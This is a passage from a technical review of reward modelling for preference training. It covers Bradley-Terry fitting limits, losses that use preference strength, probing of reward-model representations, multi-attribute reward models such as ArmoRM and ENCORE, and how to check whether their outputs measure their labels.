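which measures how far the prediction is from the data and equals zero only when $q = \omega$. The total loss averages this over all pairs, weighting each by how often evaluators compared it. So, given enough data, training finds the preference probabilities that lie closest to the evaluators' own, among all those that scalar scores can express. Mathematicians call this a projection, like the shadow of a solid object on a flat wall.

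A small example shows what the projection can lose. Three answers to the medical question differ on three attributes:

| Answer | Accuracy | Concision | Urgent-care advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | best | worst | middle |
| V | middle | best | worst |
| W | worst | middle | best |

Suppose evaluators tend to pick whichever answer is better on two of the three attributes. Then U beats V, V beats W, and W beats U. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, such cycles usually arise because different attributes decide different comparisons.

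If each of these wins happens 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ in every comparison. U must score 1.10 above V, V 1.10 above W, and W 1.10 above U. Gaps around a cycle must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score it started from, but these add up to 3.30. Xing proves that, in general, exact scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

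If evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward doesn't reflect the three-to-one preference in each comparison.

The result changes if developers show evaluators some pairs more often than others, even if the evaluators' preferences stay the same. Suppose that evaluators compare U with V ten times as often as they compare either with W. The best fit now predicts that U beats V 71% of the time, close to the true 75%. But it predicts that V beats W only 39% of the time and that W beats U only 39% of the time, both the wrong way round. The scores rank U first, W second and V last.

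Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation. They built two sets of preference probabilities with the same best-fitting scores, but scores could reproduce only one set exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the reward model's scores came close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that scores could reproduce and 6.6 for the other. More data brought the model's scores closer to the best-fitting ones but could not remove the mismatch between scores and preferences.

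Their analysis also offers a rough check on real data. If a developer draws the winning and losing answers independently for each prompt, say from a good model and a bad one, some set of scores fits exactly. Creating the winner by editing the loser breaks this independence, so developers who train on edited pairs have more reason to worry about the fit.

The choice of pairs also affects how accurate a reward model is on a given test set. The same researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. Training on the two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74.0% and 74.8%, apparently because their pairs seldom differ in the ways that matter for general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement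 with that model rather than with people.

Scores that fit the choices perfectly can still make a poor reward. Xing points out that a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats creates no cycles, so scores can express it exactly. The reward model then learns the habit as if it were a considered judgement, and ranks a worse answer higher whenever the habit outweighs the quality that evaluators noticed.

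### Putting preference strength back

Developers can keep the strength of each preference by changing the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* is useful for testing this because it has both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues trained every version of the reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and set the strength $m$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

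The *margin* loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, puts the strength inside the function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

It keeps pushing hard until the gap exceeds $m$. The *scaled* loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, puts the strength outside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The alternative to both is regression, which trains the model to predict the ratings directly, without comparisons, by minimising squared error.

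| Loss | RewardBench accuracy, from the base model | RewardBench accuracy, from the helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Plain Bradley-Terry scored 1.5 points lower than regression on helpfulness, and the scaled loss recovered most of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. The margin loss doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it also uses the strength labels but did no better than the plain version when both started from the base model. How the loss uses those labels evidently matters too.

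The right-hand column starts from a reward model already trained on helpfulness by regression. Only the scaled loss improved on that starting point, from 93.0% to 93.7%. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights a little further raised the score to 94.1%. This suggests that ratings and comparisons of the same answers contain partly different information, which fits the earlier finding that annotators often preferred one of two answers with equal ratings.

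These differences are small, and gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so sampling error alone is about half a point for each model, and the paper reports one figure per method. Compared with the plain loss, the scaled loss gained 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 on safety, but lost 1.9 on reasoning.

In the one direct comparison, using preference strength in the loss made no detectable difference to the trained policy. Wang and colleagues built the three losses into Direct Preference Optimization, and the resulting policies scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled) on Arena Hard, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

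There is also no agreed way to turn labels like "much better" into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls these losses ad hoc because they lack a model of how people choose a strength label. The choice of numbers can determine which response wins. Suppose that 60% of evaluators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The plain loss favours A. The scaled loss counts each vote for B three times, so it predicts that B wins 67% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a later version of the scaled loss with weights of 1, 3 and 10, which would raise the prediction for B to 87%. Developers who pick the weights are therefore making a value judgement about whether a minority with strong preferences should outvote a majority with mild ones.

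Regression also keeps scores mostly on the rating scale, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Training on comparisons loses this scale. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a score of −5 can be interpreted only alongside the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### What the reward model's representation contains

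A reward model with one output may still encode several qualities in its hidden state. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test this with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier (a probe) on the hidden state at the last token of the answer, which is the reward head's usual input.

Of the six tasks, harmlessness uses labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the other five use the original HelpSteer ratings. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The easy version merges the original ratings into two classes, such as helpful and unhelpful, while the hard version has three.

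The table gives accuracy on the easy version for one general-purpose model and three reward models:

| Dimension | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.5% |
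| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 74.4% |

Measuring what preference training adds requires comparing a reward model with the model it started from. Huo and colleagues identify the starting model only for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which started from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model's average is 4.4 points higher than the starting model's on the easy version and 5.0 points higher on the hard one (67.0% against 62.0%). The largest gain is on harmlessness, at more than 10 points in both versions.

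The other comparisons are looser, because the paper groups models with baselines of similar size. It compares one reward model with Qwen2 in its name to a Mistral baseline, so the gap between them reflects both preference training and the difference between model families. The baselines have probably had some preference training too, because companies usually train "Instruct" and "Chat" models on human preferences before releasing them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the baselines had extra preference training beyond that.

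A more serious problem is that the accuracies of both RM-Gemma-2B and an unrelated 3-billion-parameter reward model look like those of classifiers that give the same answer every time. RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the classifier always answered "harmful" in the easy version and always "harmless" in the hard one. The two models' scores are also within 0.2 points of each other on all six easy tasks.

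If so, the last column of the table shows how well a constant guess does, which is hard to beat. On the five HelpSteer attributes, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B never beats it by more than 0.2 points. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has the best average of the models tested, beats it by 3.0 points on helpfulness and 1.1 on correctness. The margin is large only on harmlessness.

The hidden states could still contain information about the other attributes. The training data for complexity has 12,016 answers in the basic class and only 1,859 in the expert class, so a classifier could detect some information about complexity and still predict "basic" nearly every time. Training and testing on equal numbers of answers from each class would make this clearer. Until someone does that, MRMBench is good evidence that reward models encode harmlessness, but only weak evidence about whether they encode the other attributes.

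The benchmark seems to predict how well a reward model trains a policy. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The correlation between a reward model's average score on the benchmark's hard version and its policy's win rate was 0.89. The correlation was 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, another test based on ranking pairs of answers.

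With ten reward models, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.6 to 0.97 and overlaps the interval around 0.34. The models also differed in how much data they had trained on. More data could improve both the representation and the policy, which would produce a high correlation among these ten models even if the benchmark were little help in comparing two models trained on the same amount.

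### Whether the score uses it

A successful classifier shows that the hidden state contains some information, but the reward may not use it. The reward head reduces the hidden state to one weighted sum, so a hidden state with 4,096 entries can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score, and a classifier can use information from any of them. Suppose a tiny model has one entry for correctness and one for length, with reward weights of 0 and 1. A classifier would recover correctness perfectly even though the reward depended only on length.

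A classifier's failure is inconclusive too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that restricting a probe to simple forms, such as linear ones, can make it miss information that is present but hard to extract.

Huo and colleagues try to identify which qualities a reward relies on. They compute an average hidden state for each class, and take an answer's closeness to the harmlessness averages as a sign that its reward depends on harmlessness. The calculation doesn't use the reward head, so it can't show what the reward depends on. Distance seems more useful as a warning that an answer is unfamiliar. When they dropped rollouts far from all the averages during policy training, the policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Dropping the same number of rollouts at random lowered it to 54.3%.

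Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined the scores themselves. They used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One version had trained on this dataset and the other hadn't. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 yes/no features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the dataset was meant to teach, and the rest were possible distractions such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

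$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ accounts for the effect of the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

Training on the dataset raised the reward model's coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and cut the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.09 means the harmless answer wins 89% of the time, and a gap of 0.81 means the eloquent one wins 69%. So training made the reward model favour harmless answers, though it still rewarded eloquence a fair amount.

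A second regression related the features to how each pair's scores changed between the two models. Harmlessness had an effect through both the preferred and the rejected answers, but helpfulness had an effect only through the rejected ones.

The regression comes closer than a probe to showing what the score depends on, but it still only measures correlation. If harmless answers in the dataset also tend to share an unlabelled feature, the harmlessness coefficient will include that feature's effect on the score.

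Revel and colleagues also found that, after training on this dataset, the reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% before training. (The paper's abstract words the 26% figure as if it applied only to part of the dataset, but the results give it for all the pairs.) These misranked pairs were made up of 18% of all pairs that the model had also misranked before training and 8% that it had previously ranked correctly. Training corrected a different 26% of all pairs.

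Some of those disagreements are probably errors in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its choice matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but for only 34% of the pairs that the reward model misranked both times. When two separately trained models both disagree with the human label, the label may be wrong, or the models may share a bias, such as a preference for fluent writing.

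If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, two annotators agree with probability $1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The WebGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16%. Even a perfect reward model would then disagree with about 16% of the labels, leaving about 10 of the 26 points to explain. The Anthropic labels may be noisier or cleaner than WebGPT's, so this split is only a guess. The 26% comes from a 2024 result on one small, older reward model and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the error rate of current ones.

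To test the effect of style directly, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a correctly ranked pair became misranked were 13% higher when the preferred answer lost its positive tone, and 12% higher when the rejected answer gained one.

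Developers can combine this with the halo test for annotators, which compares plain and polished versions of the same answer. Suppose annotators choose the polished version 55% of the time. If the reward model's scores also imply 55%, the model has learned the annotators' preferences, including the halo effect. If the scores imply 80%, fitting has exaggerated the preference for polish, and cleaner labels alone may not fix it.

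## Training reward models with several outputs

When a reward model has one output, you can't tell from its score whether a polished answer did well for its polish or its accuracy. Developers with ratings on several attributes can train one output for each. They usually keep the language model that produces the hidden state, called the *backbone*, and replace the single reward head with several. Training a separate reward model for each type of error is an alternative, but it takes more compute. Policy training still needs one number per answer, so each of these designs also includes a step that combines the outputs.

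### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM on an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already gone through Bradley-Terry training. They froze its backbone and fitted 19 linear outputs by regression:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - r \big\rVert_2^2$$

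Here $f(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token, $W$ has one column of weights per attribute, and $r$ is the list of 19 ratings. Five ratings come from HelpSteer, five come from UltraFeedback, five concern code, one concerns safety, and three are overall scores from other datasets. No answer had all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. The researchers kept similar attributes separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because people had rated the first and GPT-4 the second.

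The outputs are linear probes whose predictions serve as rewards. Because the backbone is frozen, they can only use information that scalar training left in the hidden state.

Most of the outputs correlated strongly with the verbosity output, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from each:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}, \qquad \operatorname{Corr}(r'_i,\, r_{\text{verb}}) = 0$$

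They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the rank correlation zero across UltraFeedback's answers. A small network, the *gate*, then reads the hidden state of the prompt alone and produces non-negative weights $g_i(x)$ that add up to 1. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

The gate learns its weights from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss while everything else stays fixed. It can therefore give safety more weight for a prompt that invites dangerous answers than for a mathematics problem.

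This example uses invented numbers to apply the equations to answer A to the medical question, which is correct but long-winded. The model's outputs for the answer are 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.80 for verbosity. The corrections $\lambda$ are 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness. The gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4, correctness 0.6 and the other attributes zero.

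$$\begin{aligned} r'_{\text{help}} &= 0.70 - 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.30\\ r'_{\text{corr}} &= 0.80 - 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.48\\ R &= 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.48 = 0.408 \end{aligned}$$

The last line reduces the vector to a scalar, $R$. An answer with adjusted ratings of 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness would also score 0.408, so a policy update that receives only $R$ would treat the two answers the same way.

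Multiplying out the same sum gives verbosity a net weight of −0.44, even though the gate's own weights are never negative. In a real example on ArmoRM's Hugging Face page, the coefficient on verbosity is −0.109, and the largest coefficient is 0.199, on code complexity.

For any one prompt, every step after the hidden state is linear, so the 19 outputs are equivalent to a single reward head:

$$R(x,y) = w(x)^\top f(x,y), \qquad w(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verb}})$$

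where $w_i$ is the column of $W$ for attribute $i$. ArmoRM thus ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as some scalar reward model would. What it adds is the ability to use a different scalar model for each prompt.

The verbosity correction is also crude, because it removes a correlation that holds on average over one dataset, while length can still help or hurt on a particular prompt. Adding the missing urgent-care advice would make an answer longer, so the correction would lower its total score unless the other outputs rose enough to compensate.

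ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the scalar model that supplied its backbone. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gate was trained on ten comparison datasets, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset for checking reasoning step by step, which may explain much of the gain on reasoning. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no scalar model trained on the same comparisons, so it is unclear how much the labelled outputs contributed.

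### Training on ratings and choices together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train the backbone as well, with a comparison output and several attribute outputs on top of it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\log\sigma\Big(w_S^\top\big[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)\big]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y)-r\big\rVert_2^2$$

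$D_S$ contains comparisons and $D_M$ contains rated answers, and the two need not share prompts. After training, developers can use the comparison output alone, average the attribute outputs, or average both kinds together.

The argument for joint training is that comparisons and ratings can each make up for a weakness in the other. A model trained only on comparisons might rely on length to predict them, while training on ratings pushes its hidden state to separate answers that differ in correctness or coherence. Comparisons are far more plentiful than careful ratings, so they can improve the hidden state used by the attribute outputs, which would otherwise be learned from little data.

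Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems, but neither settles the matter. The first shows that a second task adds information about the shared parameters, which makes the estimates less variable. Its proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased, which could fail if ratings and choices favour different answers. In the second, the average attribute score is at least $c$ times the comparison score minus some $\varepsilon$. But because the theorem assumes bounded hidden states, this holds for any two linear outputs if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure it.

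The experiments are more persuasive. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, joint training raised the comparison output's RewardBench accuracy from 68.5% to 77.8% and the attribute outputs' average from 66.0% to 79.9%. Part of the attribute outputs' gain must come from the 40,000 extra comparisons. In a cleaner test, the comparisons came from HelpSteer2's own ratings, so joint training used no new labels. There, the attribute outputs of a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 51.3% to 56.8%. The second loss seems to help even without new data, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

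The gains carried over to data unlike the training data, to varying degrees. These reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback, and the joint model also used HelpSteer2:

| Test set | Scalar model | Three scalar models combined | Joint model, comparison output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source) | 72.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 83.2% |
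| MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

On HHH-Alignment, the joint model gained almost ten points. On MT-Bench, combining three ordinary reward models worked just as well.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also tried *best-of-n* sampling, which draws up to 405 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on data from the new source, stood in for human judgement. When the joint model supplied the reward, gold scores kept rising with both methods. Averaging a scalar model with a separately trained attribute model helped under PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the scalar model alone because the attribute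 model was weak. Adding attribute scores without checking their accuracy can therefore make a reward worse.

### Weighting rules by entropy

ArmoRM's gate needs comparisons to learn its weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate theirs from the ratings alone. They selected ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. They then trained a reward model with one output per rule and gave rule $k$ the weight

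$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s)$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of answers that received rating $s$. The entropy $H_k$ is highest when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. At the default setting of $\tau = 2$, a rule with an entropy 1 higher than another's gets 39% less weight.

The method relies on a negative correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy at picking the answer that people had preferred (−0.84 on Anthropic's comparison data and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF). On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 86.0% for a learned gate, and 82.7% for a scalar model that started from the same model weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights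 scored 77.7%. This larger gap reflects an unusually weak baseline, since equal weights did worse there than random weights (80.6%).

A rule can have high entropy and still be accurate. Suppose every preferred answer satisfies some yes/no rule and every rejected answer breaks it. The rule is always right, yet it has the highest entropy a yes/no rule can have because it splits the answers evenly. ENCORE's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that fails to rate better answers higher.

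The correlation probably arises because most answers comply with most safety rules, so a clear violation is rare and decisive. The correlation could be quite different for general quality ratings. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's answers scored high on coherence, so ENCORE would probably give coherence more weight than correctness, which correlates far more closely with helpfulness.

### Finding directions without attribute labels

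Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to get several outputs from ordinary comparisons. For each pair, they subtract the loser's hidden state from the winner's:

$$z = f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)$$

*Principal component analysis* then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the next one at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward head. To fit a new user, the method measures the Bradley-Terry loss $L_j$ of each of the first 100 directions on a few of the user's choices. It then mixes these directions with weights proportional to $e^{-L_j}$, which again produces a single score.

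The researchers tested this on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which the better answer depends on which attribute the user cares about, such as humour or scientific rigour. Each mixture adapted to five examples per attribute:

| Reward heads | Accuracy, Gemma 2B backbone | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (uniform) | 84.8% | 82.3% |
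| 100 random heads (Gaussian) | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

On the smaller backbone, random heads account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained over the single head, so most of that improvement comes from adapting to the user's examples. The principal components score five or six points higher than the better random heads on both backbones.

The components also depend little on which answers the evaluators chose. Swapping the winner and loser turns their difference $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$, the matrix in the paper's derivation, unchanged. The analysis therefore finds ways in which answers differ, whether or not evaluators care about them. The derivation also assumes that the average difference has been subtracted first, which removes the clearest sign of the evaluators' choices.

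The derivation is meant to show that Bradley-Terry training leads to the same directions, but it leaves a constant unspecified. That constant is −1/4, which makes a head with all weights at zero the only solution. The method still works in practice because the user's choices determine the mixture.

Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head represents. On the smaller backbone, the same component did best on both humour and user-friendliness, so a component does not necessarily represent a single attribute.

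Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined unlabelled outputs more closely in a related design, where a *router* weights several "expert" heads according to the prompt. They trained it on questions from four topics without topic labels. After conventional training, the router spread its weight almost evenly, and on average only 60.8% of the prompts that most activated an expert belonged to that expert's main topic. Adding loss terms that penalised even routing and correlation between experts raised this share to 84.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

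In a version trained on RPR, the researchers then raised the weight of the expert associated with an attribute. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the choices that had been wrong without that expert. This intervention is much better evidence of what an expert does than a plausible description of the prompts that activate it.

### Whether an output measures its label

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict verbosity lets it separate verbosity from overall quality. Regression doesn't guarantee this separation, because any feature that predicts a label lowers the loss. The dataset's correctness and helpfulness ratings almost duplicate each other, so a single feature for general quality would fit both well. The "correctness" output could therefore have a low training loss without responding to factual errors.

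In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings alone with one trained jointly on those ratings and 40,000 comparisons. They tested both on RM-Bench, where the better answer in each pair is more detailed than the worse one, similar in style, or less detailed. The table shows the better answer's average score minus the worse answer's, in normalised units.

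| Output | Ratings only: more detailed | Similar | Less detailed | Joint: more detailed | Similar | Less detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

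In the model trained on ratings alone, the correctness output favoured the less detailed answer by 0.32, whether that answer was better or worse. It had no average preference when the styles matched, so it measured brevity on these pairs. The verbosity output hardly responded to the amount of detail.

Joint training repaired the correctness output, which then scored the better answer higher by almost the same amount in all three columns. The verbosity output began to respond to detail, but it gave more detailed answers lower scores, the opposite of what its label suggests. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on this. They may have reversed the sign in the table because they treat verbosity as a penalty. If not, a developer who subtracted this output to discourage padding would instead reward padding.

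Developers can start their own audit by comparing the correlations between outputs on new answers with the correlations between human ratings of the same answers. Outputs can reasonably correlate somewhat more than ratings, because fitting averages out some of the annotators' random errors. But if helpfulness and verbosity correlate strongly in the outputs and are almost unrelated in the ratings, the outputs share something that the annotators' judgements did not.

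Nadaf compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity with one another inside ArmoRM and inside a scalar reward model. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in the scalar model. ArmoRM thus separates some qualities more clearly, but at least two of its four directions are nearly the same. Nadaf also tested both models for biases such as favouring confident or heavily formatted answers, but used only one to three answer pairs per bias, too few to support a conclusion.

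Correlations can't identify what an output responds to, and for that developers need edits that change one attribute at a time. For the medical answer, one edit could change a dose to a wrong one of the same length, and another could repeat a true sentence in different words. The effect of edit $j$ on output $k$ is

$$M_{jk} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[\,r_k(x,y^{(j)}) - r_k(x,y)\,\big]}{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}$$

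where $y^{(j)}$ is the edited answer and sd is the standard deviation of the output over unedited answers. The wrong dose should lower correctness sharply and leave verbosity alone, while the repeated sentence should do the reverse. People should check a sample of the edits, since a language model asked to pad an answer may also add a new claim.

The remaining check is to compare each output with new human ratings of answers from the current policy, ideally with each annotator rating only one attribute. The correctness output should predict correctness ratings better than the helpfulness output does. If it doesn't, the separate label has added nothing that a developer can use. No audit of this kind seems to have been published for ArmoRM, the joint model or ENCORE, which have all been tested mainly on overall preference. MRMBench doesn't provide one, because it trains new classifiers on a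 reward model's hidden state instead of testing the model's own outputs.

### When the extra ratings pay off

If several linear outputs are combined with fixed weights $c_k$, they are equivalent to a single linear output with weight vector $\sum_k c_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector of output $k$. They can then rank answers only as a scalar model could, so any advantage must come from their effect on training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found no such advantage, as regression on all five attributes did slightly worse than regression on helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues add that a single attribute makes the model easier to train and run. A scalar model is the sensible default when attributes overlap heavily and the developer only needs to rank answers by one standard.

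Separate outputs are more useful when the weights need to change by prompt, as in ArmoRM, or by user. Even then, the list of attributes limits what reweighting can do. When Wang, Mu and colleagues used 50 examples per attribute to reweight ArmoRM's outputs for preferences in RPR, average accuracy rose by only 0.63 points, and it didn't change on five of the seven attributes. Their own unlabelled experts gained 25.81 points. None of ArmoRM's 19 ratings covers humour or storytelling, so the result is weak evidence about whether its labels are accurate. It does suggest that developers should be wary of paying for a fixed list of attributes if they can't predict which ones users will care about.

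Joint training is attractive when a developer has many comparisons and can collect a modest number of ratings. An 8-billion-parameter joint model matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4% on RewardBench's four main categories with about 100,000 training examples, while ArmoRM used roughly 1.6 million. The two models have different backbones, so joint training may not fully explain the result. In policy training, the comparison output alone did about as well as the average of the comparison and attribute outputs, so the attribute outputs need not be part of the reward.

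Developers can also use attribute outputs to monitor policy training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary scalar reward model, the attribute scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Developers watching only the rising scalar reward would have missed this early warning. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the joint model's comparison output as the reward, all five attribute scores rose. This result is weaker evidence because the attribute outputs share a backbone with that reward, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the backbone could raise both. Attribute outputs used for monitoring should therefore come from a model that doesn't supply the reward.

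## Keeping the evaluators' reasons

Evaluators' written reasons, such as the justifications in HelpSteer3, can include objections that no rating scale covers, for instance that an advertisement never names its product. Generative reward models seem well suited to learning from these reasons because the models also write reasons, but developers typically train them by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, without using the evaluators' reasons.

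### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why a correct verdict is weak evidence that a reward model reasoned well. A model seldom reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. Suppose a reward model identifies the better answer in some comparisons and guesses in the rest. If its overall accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/a$ of its correct verdicts, or one in three at 75% accuracy.

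The researchers checked how often correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with critiques that didn't match the human ones. The last column below shows the result of applying the guessing formula to each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
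| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 53.9% |

Guessing alone would produce about this many flawed critiques. Some of these verdicts probably rest on cues such as neat formatting, which accompany the better answer more often than not. Relying on such cues is worse than guessing, because a policy can learn to produce them.

Training only on verdicts does not correct this, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Rewarding a correct verdict therefore also reinforces the reasons written before it, whether they are sound or invented.

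### Counting the reasons a model recovers

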